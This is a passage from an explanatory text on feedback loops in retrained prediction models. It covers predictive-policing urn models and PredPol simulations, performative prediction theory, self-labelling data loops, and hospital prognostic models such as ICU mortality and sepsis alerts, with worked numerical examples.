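Take the same two Oakland neighbourhoods. From Lum and Isaac's data, Ensign and colleagues estimated 3.69 drug-use incidents a day in the busier one and 2.82 in the other. If reports and discoveries have equal weight, the busier area's share x stops moving when it equals that area's share of the new balls:

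x = (3.69x + 3.69) / (3.69x + 2.82(1 − x) + 3.69 + 2.82).

The officer spends a fraction x of the days in the busier area. In the numerator, 3.69x represents discoveries there and 3.69 represents reports from there. The denominator is the total of discoveries and reports from both areas. Solving the equation gives x = 59.9%. A proportionate share would be 3.69/6.51, or 56.7%, so the reports reduce the error from 43 percentage points to about three.

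The remaining error depends heavily on how much weight discoveries have in the records. Solving the equation for other weights gives the following results.

| Weight of discoveries | Long-run share of patrols in the busier area |
|---|---|
| 0% (reports only) | 56.7% |
| 10% | 57.0% |
| 50% | 59.9% |
| 90% | 77.6% |
| 100% (discoveries only) | 100% |

Burglary records, which come mostly from victims, would therefore belong near the top of the table, and records of street drinking near the bottom.

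Reports have a larger effect when the two crime rates are equal: the share then approaches 50% whatever the starting counts. Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, remarks that many people find this counterintuitive, because it holds even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and only one of the other.

### How long the climb takes

Proving that B ends up with all the patrols doesn't tell us how long it takes. The two colours grow rather like savings accounts with interest rates of 10% and 11%. By the time the larger count has doubled 11 times, the smaller has doubled 10 times. Pemantle gives the exact version, in which the smaller count grows in proportion to the larger count raised to the power 10/11. Halving the ratio of the smaller count to the larger therefore takes 2¹¹, or about 2,000, times as many records.

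Suppose each area starts with 50 recorded incidents. For B's share to reach two thirds, the urn needs roughly 102,400 black balls and 51,200 red ones. One patrol a day would take nearly 4,000 years to find that many crimes, and 100 patrols a day would take about 40 years. The famous example of 10% against 11% is mathematically correct, but the result would take too long for any police force to observe.

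The ratio falls faster when the rates differ more. With the rates for the two Oakland neighbourhoods, halving the ratio takes about 19 times as many records, which is still slow for a department that already has years of data.

### Why discarding old data speeds it up

Real programs tend to discard old records or give them less weight. PredPol does both. It uses data from a limited period and gives each crime less weight as it ages. This is sensible if crime patterns change, but it makes the feedback much stronger.

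In an urn model that keeps every ball, each new ball has less influence than the last. Pemantle and Skyrms point out in *Time to absorption in discounted reinforcement models* that the nth step accounts for only 1/n of everything learned so far. If past steps instead lose weight at a constant rate, the newest step always accounts for at least a fixed fraction of the total, so the score can keep moving without slowing down.

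Ensign and colleagues simulated this by giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing every day. With the two Oakland rates and no reports from residents, the urn would settle at around 350 balls. The ratio of the quieter area's balls to the busier area's would then halve about every 280 days, no matter how many years the patrols had already run.

Forgetting also changes what happens when the crime rates are equal. Pemantle and Skyrms, in *Network formation by reinforcement learning*, cite a theorem that in the basic urn with discounting, only one colour comes up from some point on. In the simulated version, the last red ball may disappear by chance, and after that the officer never visits A again. A system that keeps all its records preserves a false difference between two identical areas, whereas one that forgets can increase that difference until every visit goes to one area. When the crime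 rates are unequal, the area with less crime can also end up with all the visits in this way.

The time this takes varies widely between models. Pemantle and Skyrms studied a model of six people who choose partners according to past meetings, and proved that the group always eventually splits into separate cliques. After a million steps, 994 of 1,000 simulated groups had split when the weight of past meetings fell by 40% at each step, but none had split when it fell by 20%. An outcome that is certain in the long run may therefore take too long for anyone to observe.

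### The urn and PredPol in simulation

Ensign and colleagues ran their urn model 1,000 times, for 1,000 days each, with starting counts from Oakland's police records. They compared the two neighbourhoods with the most recorded incidents, and also compared the busiest neighbourhood with one picked at random. The random neighbourhood had 7 recorded incidents and the busiest had 609, but estimated drug use was 2.36 incidents a day in the first and 3.69 in the second. The records thus differed by a factor of 87 and estimated drug use by a factor of 1.6.

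With discoveries only, the busiest neighbourhood's share moved towards 100% in both comparisons. When reports were included at equal weight, its share still settled too high, but much closer to the proportionate level. These results match the theory.

Ensign and colleagues say they found similar results when no balls disappeared. The direction is the same, but the change should be slower. By the growth rule above, an urn that kept every ball would have moved the busier of the top two neighbourhoods from 62% to only about 70% in 1,000 days. With 1% of balls disappearing each day, the same arithmetic gives more than 90%, so the sharp concentration within three years depends on balls disappearing.

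They also replaced the urn with PredPol's algorithm, trained each day on the previous 180 days of records. The officer's destination was again chosen at random, in proportion to the two predicted crime rates. Across 300 separate simulations of a year, the predictions varied widely and didn't settle at the correct shares. Adding many reported incidents didn't solve the problem. This result is weaker than the one for the urn, because it shows that the algorithm failed to learn the true rates, but not that it always concentrated patrols in one area.

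### What happens when the assumptions change

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing Systems* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) used real crime records from Baltimore to simulate 300 days of patrols by 40 or 400 officers across many neighbourhoods rather than two. If a neighbourhood had k officers, they detected each crime there with probability 1 − 0.5ᵏ, which is 50% for one officer and 87.5% for three. Each extra officer therefore added fewer records than the one before, whereas in the urn model twice as many visits produce twice as many discoveries.

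The researchers compared PredPol with ordinary hot-spot maps, which show where recorded crime is densest. Relative to the crime in each neighbourhood, PredPol's patrols became more unevenly spread over time in all eight scenarios. The same happened in six scenarios with a map based on the last month of crime, and in three with a map based on at least a year. The two maps used the same method and differed only in how far back their data went, so this comparison supports the point about forgetting made with the urn. The maps' results also show that the loop doesn't require sophisticated software. Averaged over the whole period, though, PredPol was more accurate than the maps in seven of the eight scenarios and spread patrols more evenly in six.

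Scores didn't climb steadily in Baltimore, because real crime moved around and reports drew patrols to new places. Patrols drifted towards Black neighbourhoods when PredPol used only records of aggravated assault, but towards White ones in most scenarios when it used all crime records. The study treats the police database as a complete list of crimes, so it can't show how skewed the database already was.

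Residents' reports move the urn towards the true split of crime only if people in both areas are equally likely to call the police. Suppose crime is equal in A and B, but A's residents report it half as often. Two thirds of the reports then come from B. In the long run, B also gets two thirds of the patrols, and since patrols find equally many crimes per visit in both areas, two thirds of the discoveries come from B. These discoveries are accurate, but they appear to confirm the error in the reports. Semsar and colleagues describe a similar result from a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues. The simulation used only crimes reported by victims, and its models predicted too few hot spots in districts where people rarely reported crime.

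**Patrols in proportion to scores.** In the urn model, an area with 60% of the balls gets 60% of the patrols. Many agencies favour high scores more strongly. If the odds of a patrol depended on the square of each area's share, that area would get 69% of the patrols (36 to 16). Pemantle shows that under such rules one area ends up with all the patrols, even if the two are identical, and that early chance events decide which. PredPol's practice of flagging the top 20 grid squares is more extreme still, since the 21st gets no extra patrols.

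The urn records how many crimes officers found but not how often they looked. Suppose 900 patrols in B find 99 crimes and 100 patrols in A find 10. By count, B looks about ten times worse. Dividing by the number of patrols gives the correct rates, 11% in B and 10% in A. A department that logged its patrols could avoid the error, provided it kept sending some to A and officers were equally likely to notice crime in both places. Ensign and colleagues propose a filter based on the same idea, which discards some of the discoveries from heavily patrolled areas.

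The urn model assumes no deterrence, so patrols find crimes but never prevent any. In the Los Angeles trials, Mohler and colleagues estimated that patrols guided by the algorithm reduced crime by 7.4% on average. This deterrence partly cancels the feedback loop, because patrols prevent some of the crimes they would otherwise record.

This would stop the climb only if the effect were large enough. With crime rates of 10% and 11%, constant patrolling would have to cut crime in B by more than 9% before an officer found less crime there than in A. For the two Oakland neighbourhoods, it would have to cut crime by about 24%. A reduction of 7.4% would be too small in both cases, although that figure describes whole police divisions under ordinary patrols and might not apply to a small area that officers never leave. If constant patrolling cut crime in the first example by 20%, and a smaller share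 of patrols cut it by proportionately less, B's share of patrols would level off at about 71%.

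## When does repeated retraining run away, and when does it settle?

In the urn model, one area ended up with all the patrols when the records came only from patrols, but the shares settled when the records also included residents' reports. Whether any other model retrained on data it has influenced runs away or settles depends mainly on how strongly the recorded outcomes respond to its scores. Most of what researchers know about this comes from proofs about idealised systems.

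### Stable models and optimal models

The standard theory comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020). In textbook machine learning, the data come from a fixed source, and the program looks for the model with the smallest error on them. *Performative Prediction* replaces the fixed source with a map, D(θ). θ stands for the numbers that define a model, such as the weight it gives to income, and D(θ) is the data the world produces while that model is in use.

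A model is stable if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model. A model is optimal if it has the smallest possible error in use, counting its own effect on the data. The two can differ, for example when a coin's chance of heads depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and each extra percentage point in the forecast raises the true rate by a quarter of a point. Starting from 50%, retraining raises the forecast to 60%, then 62.5%, then 63.1%, and it settles at 63.3%, where the forecast matches the true rate.

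The optimal forecast is 70%. The coin then lands heads only 65% of the time, so the forecast is too high, but its average squared error is slightly smaller (0.230 against 0.232) because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, call this steering, in which a model reduces its error by pushing the data towards outcomes that are easier to predict. They contrast it with learning, in which the model fits the current data better. An "optimal" risk score in this sense could therefore be worse for the people it scores.

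*The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) gives simple cases in which retraining finds the optimal model because deployment shifts only the average of the data. If deployment also changes the spread of the data, retraining can settle on a worse model.

An operator can easily check whether a model is stable by collecting new data, fitting a new model and seeing whether it does any better than the old one. But Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data that such a model produces never contradict it. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that predictions can match the outcomes they cause and still explain none of the variation in them. If borrowers' default rate always equalled the score their lender gave them, a score of 50% for everyone would be exactly right but would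 not help the lender tell good borrowers from bad. A score of zero for everyone would also be exactly right, and nobody would default.

### The condition for settling

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

The constant ε limits how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit. β measures how quickly the slope of the error changes with the data, and γ measures how sharply the error rises as a model moves away from the best fit. Their ratio, β/γ, limits how far the best-fitting model can move when the data change by one unit. The product εβ/γ therefore limits how far the retrained model can move when the deployed model changes by one unit, and the condition requires this product to be less than 1.

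Each retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by εβ/γ or less. If εβ/γ is 0.5, ten retrainings leave less than a thousandth of the original distance. Perdomo and colleagues also constructed examples in which retraining never settles because the data respond too strongly or the error function has the wrong shape.

### The simplest case

Hardt's paper on stable signals contains a version simple enough to work out by hand:

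next score = stable signal + feedback strength × current score.

The stable signal is the part of the outcome that does not depend on which model is deployed. The feedback strength is how much the next round's recorded outcomes rise when the deployed score rises by one point. For the coin, it was 0.25.

Once the score has settled, the next score equals the current one, so score = signal + strength × score. Moving both score terms to the left gives score × (1 − strength) = signal, and therefore

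settled score = signal / (1 − strength).

A feedback strength of 0.5 eventually doubles the signal, 0.8 multiplies it by five and 0.9 by ten. Each retraining multiplies the gap between the current score and the settled one by the feedback strength, so stronger feedback also makes the score settle more slowly.

At a strength of 1, the formula divides by zero and the score never settles. With a signal of 0.10, the score starts at 0.10, rises by 0.10 with each retraining, and reaches 1 after nine. At a strength of 1.2, it reaches 0.99 after five. A probability can't exceed 1, so in practice the response must weaken at some point, and a runaway score ends up near a ceiling.

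A self-cancelling loop has a negative strength. At −0.5, a score of 0.10 falls to 0.05, then rises to 0.075, and eventually settles at about 0.067. Below −1, the swings get larger with each retraining.

The urn fits this pattern if the program uses only the newest records. When two areas have equal crime and the records come only from patrols, an area's share of the new records equals its current share of the patrols. The strength is 1 and the signal is zero, so any starting share persists. If the program also counts residents' reports at equal weight, those reports make up two thirds of the new records, and half of them come from each area. The signal and the strength are then both one third, so the share settles at one half.

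### Two groups with the same signal

Suppose a lender charges higher interest to borrowers with higher scores. Groups A and B both have a signal of 0.10, meaning that 10% would default at a score of zero. Both start with a score of 0.10. Borrowers in B have smaller savings, so higher interest pushes more of them into default. The feedback strength is 0.5 in A and 0.8 in B.

| Number of retrainings | Score in A | Score in B |
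|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.150 | 0.180 |
| 2 | 0.175 | 0.244 |
| 3 | 0.188 | 0.295 |
| 5 | 0.197 | 0.369 |
| 10 | 0.200 | 0.457 |
| Settled | 0.200 | 0.500 |

Both scores settle, but B's settles at 2.5 times A's, only because of the different response to the score. The settled scores are accurate. In B, for example, half the borrowers now default, as the score predicts. A lender who compared scores with outcomes would find nothing wrong, even though four fifths of B's default rate comes from the response to the scores.

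Group A's score comes within one percentage point of its settled value after four retrainings, while group B's takes 17. If the lender retrained once a year, B's score would rise for many years, and for much of that time it would be hard to distinguish from a runaway score.

The formula also magnifies real changes. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) studies data that respond to the model and also drift for outside reasons. If a recession raised the signal in B by two points, from 0.10 to 0.12, the settled score would rise by ten, from 0.50 to 0.60.

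Groups can also differ in how easily they adapt to a decision rule. *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes two groups with the same spread of ability, where everyone above 0.5 is qualified. People can raise their measured ability a little, but one group has a budget of 0.2 for this and the other only 0.01. Retraining raises the pass mark from 0.5 to 0.625 to keep out unqualified people who have raised their measured ability. At that mark, the model classifies everyone in the first group correctly but only 88% of the second. The other 12% are qualified people it turns down.

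Jin and colleagues also found that common fairness corrections, such as penalizing the difference in error between groups, can prevent retraining from settling.

### What a penalty on high scores does

Hardt's way of controlling strong feedback is to penalise large scores during training. The program minimises the squared error plus a penalty times the square of the score, which changes the recursion to

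next score = (signal + strength × current score) / (1 + penalty).

The score now settles at signal / (1 + penalty − strength). With positive feedback, retraining converges whenever the strength is less than 1 plus the penalty, so a large enough penalty can stop any runaway of this kind.

With a penalty of 1, the score settles at 0.10/1.5, or about 0.067, in A and at 0.10/1.2, or about 0.083, in B. The ratio of B's score to A's falls from 2.5 to 1.25. Because lower scores also lead to lower interest, B's default rate falls from 50% to about 17%.

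The scores are now half the actual default rates, which are 13% for borrowers in A and 17% for those in B. A lender who kept an old threshold of 0.10 would no longer flag anyone in either group. Borrowers in B also still score 25% higher than borrowers in A with the same signal. A penalty of 9 would reduce this difference to about 3%, but both scores would be close to 0.01. An operator who knows the feedback strength in each group could calculate the signal of 0.10 directly. Hardt shows how to estimate that strength from successive models.

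### Does retraining find the stable signal?

Hardt draws an optimistic conclusion from this mathematics: retraining converges on the stable signal even when the model's own influence is much stronger. In his example, clicks on a platform depend 90% on how prominently the model displays an item and 10% on the item's quality. Early rankings mostly reflect the rankings before them, but repeated retraining eventually ranks the items by quality.

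The arithmetic supports this if the feedback strength is the same for every item, because each signal is then multiplied by the same number and the settled scores keep the order of the signals. Hardt proves a similar result for positive feedback of any strength if the operator rescales the scores to a fixed overall size after each retraining. The direction of the scores, meaning their proportions to one another, then converges on the direction of the signal, unless the scores start in exactly the opposite direction.

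Hardt points out that the ranking stays the same but the absolute numbers change. That is enough for an agency that always checks the 500 highest scores, but not for one that acts on every score above a fixed threshold. If the strength is 0.8 for everyone, people with a signal of only 0.06 eventually reach a threshold of 0.30.

Even the ranking can be wrong when feedback differs between people. Suppose group A has a signal of 0.12 and a feedback strength of 0.5, while group B has a signal of 0.08 and a feedback strength of 0.8. The scores settle at 0.24 in A and 0.40 in B, so the group with the lower underlying risk has the higher score. Hardt's paper gives formulas for this case and notes that the settled scores need not follow the signal. Rescaling isn't a general remedy either, because the proof for uneven feedback requires that the feedback leave the signal's proportions unchanged. The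 lending example doesn't meet this condition, since equal scores of 0.10 return as 0.05 in A and 0.08 in B.

Hardt's result also assumes that every kind of case keeps appearing in the training data, in any proportion. Selective labels can violate this assumption, as happened when the lender stopped lending in the factory town.

The stable signal can be biased, because it may include the effects of past treatment. In the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, the signal would include any lower spending on Black patients that the software did not cause.

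Feedback can widen such a bias in absolute terms. If uneven recording gives A a signal of 0.10 and B a signal of 0.15, and the feedback strength is 0.8 for both, the scores settle at 0.50 and 0.75. The gap grows from 5 points to 25, although the ratio between the groups stays the same.

### When decisions follow a threshold

The recursion assumes that outcomes respond smoothly to the score. Thresholds break this assumption, because a tiny change in the score can determine whether somebody gets treatment or a loan.

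Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which no model is stable. It amounts to an extreme version of the school dropout forecasts that Kehrenberg and colleagues discuss. Suppose a school helps pupils whose predicted dropout risk is 50% or more, and every pupil graduates with help and drops out without it. If the model predicts a risk of 0% for everyone, nobody gets help and everyone drops out, so the next model predicts 100%. Everyone then gets help and graduates, so the model after that predicts 0% again, and the predictions alternate forever.

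A threshold can also create two stable scores for the same people. Suppose an agency intervenes when a group's score is 30% or more, and 60% of the group have a bad outcome if it intervenes but only 10% do if it doesn't. A group that starts with a score of 25% moves to 10% at the next retraining and stays there. An identical group with a mistaken score of 35% moves to 60% and stays there. Here an error in the starting score becomes permanent, whereas in the smooth recursion it fades whenever the strength is between −1 and 1.

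Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call the usual assumption that a model's influence is weak and smooth "patently false in practice", partly because doctors and schools often act on thresholds. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that even when the influence is smooth, once it is slightly too strong to guarantee convergence, finding a stable model can be as hard as finding an equilibrium in a general game, a problem with no known fast solution. This is a worst-case result, and many systems may be easier.

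Farina and Perdomo avoid the problem by letting the operator choose at random among several models. Some mixture of models is always stable, even if outcomes jump at a threshold, and their method finds one after relatively few deployments when the error function is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped). The school, for example, could choose at random each year between predicting 49.9% and predicting 50%. Over many years, half the pupils would drop out, and no single prediction would fit the combined records noticeably better. Half the cohorts would still go without help that works, even though the model had settled.

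### Models that label their own training data

Some models produce labels that later models learn from. For example, people may use a program to tag their photos and then post the tagged photos online, where developers collect them to train the next version. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) studies how biases change under this kind of feedback.

They illustrate the problem with photos of women who work in healthcare. Suppose two thirds are nurses and one third are doctors, and nothing in the photos distinguishes them. The most accurate strategy is to label everyone a nurse, which is right two thirds of the time. If a model using this strategy labels 100 new photos and they are added to a dataset of 300, the share labeled as nurses rises from 67% to 75%. A model that assigned labels at random in the original proportions would be right less often but would keep the share at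 about 67%.

In each round of their set-up, people label m new examples and the current model labels k. All of them join the existing data, and the developer trains a new model on the whole collection. Suppose a model's output never differs from its training data by more than a fixed error on some measure of bias, such as the share of people labelled as nurses. Taori and Hashimoto proved that the total bias added by feedback and by the model itself can then never exceed

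(m + k)/m × error.

This has the same form as the settled score in Hardt's recursion. Each model adds its own error to the bias it inherits, and the share of labels that come from models, k/(m + k), acts as the feedback strength. If people label half of the new examples, the limit is twice the error, so an error of two percentage points could grow to four. If they label a fifth, the limit is five times the error, and the same two points could grow to ten.

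Taori and Hashimoto tested this in three simulations with real learning programs:

- **Pictures of animals and vehicles.** Half of the pictures showed dogs. After 90 rounds, the share that the model labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points when models made 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when they made half. Overall accuracy improved because the dataset had grown tenfold.
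- **Photos of people doing everyday activities.** For activities in which the labels were about 70% female, the first model already predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, this had risen to 97% with 80% model-made labels and 95% with half. For activities with mostly male labels, predictions became more male.
- **Sentence completion.** A small language model, GPT-2, completed sentences, and models wrote 80% of the new examples. When it picked words at random according to their probabilities, the average number of quotation marks, a sign of repetitive text, rose from 0.4 to 0.6 in 13 rounds. When it searched for the most probable continuation, the number rose from 2.5 to 5.7.

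In the photo experiment, most of the bias was present before any feedback. The first model exaggerated the female share by 20 percentage points, and retraining added five to seven more, with the share already close to 100%. The formula's upper limit was above 100% in both cases, so it didn't constrain the result. Under the search method, the rise in quotation marks exceeded the predicted limit. Taori and Hashimoto had estimated the error from the first model alone, and later models could have larger errors.

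Feedback didn't always make the text worse. The share of toxic completions stayed at 14.5% with random choice and fell to 11.5% with the search method, although 23% of the original human text was toxic.

To stabilise the search method, the researchers trained the language model for five times as long, so that it fitted its training examples much more closely. The final number of quotation marks fell from 5.7 to 0.8. But the model became far worse at predicting new text, and a quarter of its five-word sequences came straight from the training data, up from 11%.

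Hardt's paper finds that for language models, any constant share of fresh human data eventually removes the initial error. This result is more favourable because Hardt assumes each model reproduces its training data perfectly. A model that labels every uncertain photo "nurse" adds a new error each round, so the bias never disappears completely. Keeping old data also slows recovery. By Hardt's formula, if a fifth of each round's additions are human and the developer discards nothing, the total number of rounds must grow about 32-fold to halve the remaining error.

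Both analyses assume that human labels keep their original quality, an assumption that may not hold if people start to follow the model. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) describes loops in which users rely heavily on a model's predictions, which then feed back into its data. It gives conditions under which the model's measured errors shrink towards zero, and tests the theory on two synthetic datasets. For example, if home sellers set their prices by a model's estimates, the estimates will match sale prices more and more closely, even if the model has learned nothing new about houses.

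## What happens in hospitals when a model is retrained on care it has changed?

In hospitals, self-reinforcing and self-cancelling loops can both affect the same patient records, which may not show whether a prediction influenced the care. Most of what researchers know about the effect of retraining on such records comes from replaying old patient data with invented effects added.

### When a forecast of death leads doctors to withhold treatment

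*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the self-reinforcing case with ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. In its example, a hospital offers ECMO only to patients with a predicted chance of survival of at least 10%. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so doctors withhold ECMO and the patient dies. The same happens to similar patients until 2025, and when developers retrain the model on records from those years, the predicted chance of survival falls to 0%.

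This is an illustration that nobody observed in a hospital, but one patient's outcome could be enough to start such a loop. If the original records covered 33 transplant patients, three survivors would give a survival rate of 9%, while four would give 12% and keep the group eligible. Once the group is below the cut-off, the model's new data can't show any improvement in ECMO, just as the lender's data couldn't show that the factory town had recovered.

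Using the cut-off also means assuming that the patients with the worst outlook benefit least from treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that this may be true of someone with end-stage heart failure who can't have a transplant, but that other patients may be very likely to die and still benefit from ECMO.

Doctors' own forecasts can distort records in the same way, as with the cardiac-arrest patients whom Shen and colleagues studied. In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, experts reviewed the cases of 1,431 patients who died after doctors limited or withdrew life support. They believed that 913 of them (64%) would have had a chance of recovery if treatment had continued. This is opinion, and some of the chances may have been small. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and looking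 for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast, the only ones whose outcomes can show that the forecast was wrong.

### When an alert prevents what it predicts

Balcarcel and colleagues describe a self-cancelling case in which a model warns that a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Staff give fluids and a steroid straight away, and the patient's blood pressure stays stable. The records now contain a high score with no event after it. The better the treatment works, the more the model seems to overestimate the risk, and staff may stop trusting it.

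Retraining can turn this apparent error into a real one. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) describes what it calls naive updating, in which developers fit a new model to the latest records as if no score had influenced them, then replace the old model with it. The first model estimated patients' risk under ordinary care, while the second estimates the risk of patients whose doctors have seen the first model's score. Once the second model replaces the first, doctors no longer see that score, so the new estimate describes care that patients no longer receive.

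One of their examples is a drug that makes emergency admission to hospital more likely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of patients on the drug need emergency admission, compared with 10% of similar patients who don't take it. The first model estimates this correctly, and doctors take 80% of the users off the drug. Only 12% of the original users are then admitted. The second model still counts all of them as taking the drug, because its data record who was on it when the scores were calculated. It therefore puts the extra risk at 2 percentage points instead of 10. If doctors respond in proportion to the extra risk, they now take only 16% of users off the drug, and admissions rise again.

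| Model in use | Predicted risk for users | Users taken off the drug | Users admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 80% | 12% |
| Second | 12% | 16% | 18.4% |
| Third | 18.4% | 67% | 13.3% |
| Fourth | 13.3% | 26% | 17.4% |
| Settled | 15.6% | 44% | 15.6% |

The feedback strength here is −0.8, so the swings shrink with each retraining. Liley and colleagues proved that this kind of loop can settle at exactly one score. If the feedback strength at that score is −1 or below, the predictions eventually alternate between two values.

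Settling isn't necessarily a good result. In the example, 15.6% of users are admitted in every later round, while keeping the first model would have held admissions at 12%. The settled score correctly predicts what happens when it is in use, but it understates the drug's extra risk by nearly half.

Liley and colleagues also constructed a case in which a better method of fitting the model lowers measured accuracy, because the earlier model has changed the outcomes. A hospital might then reject the better method. The researchers suggest keeping the old score, rather than replacing it, and adding a second one for the risk that remains after doctors have acted on the first. They proved that, in a simplified setting, this can bring everyone to about the same level of risk, though possibly at a cost no hospital could afford.

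### Simulations in which false alarms become deaths

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated a self-reinforcing loop using 31,269 intensive-care stays at a hospital in Boston. About 10% of the patients had died. Whenever the model predicted death for a patient who had survived, the researchers changed the record to a death, as if doctors had believed the forecast and switched the patient to palliative care. They left the records of actual deaths unchanged, assuming those patients would have died whatever the model predicted. They then updated the model on the altered records and tested it on unaltered ones.

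After each update, the researchers reset the threshold to give a false positive rate of 20% on the data collected so far. With logistic regression, the actual false positive rate kept rising over 50 updates while the AUC stayed stable.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Out of 1,000 patients, 900 would survive with normal care. The model flags 180 of them (20%), and all 180 die. None of the 720 recorded survivors was flagged, so the model's false positive rate appears to be zero. To return to the intended 20%, the operator lowers the threshold until the model flags another 144. It now flags 324 of every 900 patients who would survive with normal care, or 36%, and after one more round it flags 49%. The AUC doesn't change, because the model still ranks patients in the same order. In the simulation, the threshold also depended on older, unaltered records, which would slow the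 rise. Keeping the threshold fixed made the problem worse.

With the feedback loop, a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) also did worse when the researchers updated it every year than when they never updated it. Yearly updates made it do much better only when there was no feedback.

The rise in false positives also depended on how the model was updated. It was largest when each update made a small adjustment using only the newest batch of records, and smallest when the model was trained on all the data, including records from before deployment. Refitting on the past year alone was among the worst methods, although Adam and colleagues note that earlier research, which did not include feedback, had recommended it to handle a change in the same hospital's record system. As in the urn model, discarding old data strengthens the loop, here because only the records from before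 deployment are unaffected by the model.

In a second paper, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) tested neural networks of different sizes. With an initial false positive rate of 20%, the largest network deteriorated much faster than logistic regression, although it was more accurate without feedback once it had enough data. A larger network can fit more of the false deaths. When the initial rate was 10%, size made no clear difference. In a test on income data, frequent updates did measurable extra harm only when the researchers used a recent window of records instead of keeping all the old ones.

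The team also tried to identify the altered records afterwards, but in a set of credit data, none of three methods did better than guessing. On the hospital data, the most effective remedy in both papers was to leave out every new patient the model had flagged.

These simulations mostly assume the worst case, in which every false alarm leads to a death. In the first paper, false positives rose much more slowly when doctors followed the model only part of the time. The results are therefore better for comparing the risks of different ways of updating a model than for predicting how quickly a real hospital's model would deteriorate.

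### Simulations in which the treatment works

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated loops that are mainly self-cancelling. (The study later appeared in a medical journal as *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*.) They used data on 130,000 patients from a New York hospital system and the same Boston hospital. They mainly varied the share of correct warnings that lead doctors to act and prevent the bad outcome, using values from 0% to 75%. They also assumed that false reassurance does some harm, so they assigned bad outcomes to 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly rated safe.

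In the first scenario, developers regularly retrain a model that predicts death after admission to intensive care. The researchers set its threshold to catch 90% of deaths. Even when only 5% of correct warnings prevented a death, one retraining lowered the AUC from 0.82 to 0.74 and raised the false positive rate from 56% to 73%. Performance roughly levelled off after about one more retraining. The retrained models tended to underestimate risk, as Liley's theory predicts.

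This is a large fall for so few prevented deaths, and the assumption about false reassurance may explain part of it. If 10% of 1,000 patients die, the model catches 90 of the deaths, and 5% of those warnings save four or five people. The model also correctly rates 396 of the 900 survivors as safe, and assuming that false reassurance kills 1% of them adds about four deaths. These patients look healthy, so a model has to flag many more people to catch them. Averaged over all retrainings, the false positive rate was 40% with no effect on care, 52% when 5% of correct warnings worked and 59% when 50% did. This fits the explanation, because a tenfold increase in prevented deaths made fairly little difference.

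In the second scenario, a hospital uses one model to prevent kidney injury and later builds another to predict death. Kidney injury can lead to death, so the first model also prevents some of the deaths the second would have learned from. A hospital could therefore damage the training data for a model that nobody has yet planned. Of 1,074 deaths in the second model's training data, 404 were linked to kidney injury. When half of the correct kidney warnings worked, 185 of those deaths were no longer in the data. The second model's AUC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, but its false positive rate rose from 37% to 46%.

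In the third scenario, several models run at once, each making its prediction from the patient's current test results. When doctors act on one prediction, the patient's condition changes, and the other predictions may no longer apply. The more often doctors followed the models, the more the results depended on which prediction they happened to act on first.

Vaid and colleagues tried two corrections in the first two scenarios. One marked patients in the data whose doctors had acted on a prediction, and the other removed those patients. Neither fully restored the models' performance.

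### An early-warning system in Toronto

These simulations don't show how often a real alert changes an outcome. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues studied this for CHARTwatch, a model that has predicted which patients will deteriorate on the medical wards of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since October 2020. The hospital wanted to know whether to retrain it. The researchers surveyed clinicians about 100 consecutive alerts and checked the patients' charts. Clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34. Patients received more follow-up care when clinicians agreed with the alert.

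The team then simulated retraining under a range of assumptions based on their observations. The simulation closest to the real system assumed that the model catches 70% of patients who would deteriorate and that 10% of those alerts save the patient. Of every 1,000 bad outcomes that would otherwise have occurred, 70 would then be missing from the records. The AUC changed by less than 2% at each retraining, but the losses added up.

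This is much milder than the result from Vaid and colleagues, even though a larger share of alerts worked. The hospitals, models and outcomes differ, so the two results can't be compared directly. The Toronto study comes closest to measuring a loop in use, because its assumptions are based on real alerts. But it didn't include a retrained model in use on the wards, and 100 alerts are too few to estimate an effect of around 10% precisely.

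Colacci and colleagues also tried removing every patient who had triggered an alert but then had no bad outcome, since the alert might have saved them. They concluded that this may help, but most of those alerts may have been false alarms. Suppose 100 patients trigger alerts, 40 of them would have deteriorated without one, and the alerts save four. Removing the 64 who stayed well leaves 36 patients, all of whom deteriorated. A model trained on them could predict that such patients always deteriorate, although the true risk without an alert is 40%. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) describes a similar trade-off in testing models. Using all patients includes outcomes that treatment has changed, but untreated patients alone may not be representative.

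### What updating does without a loop

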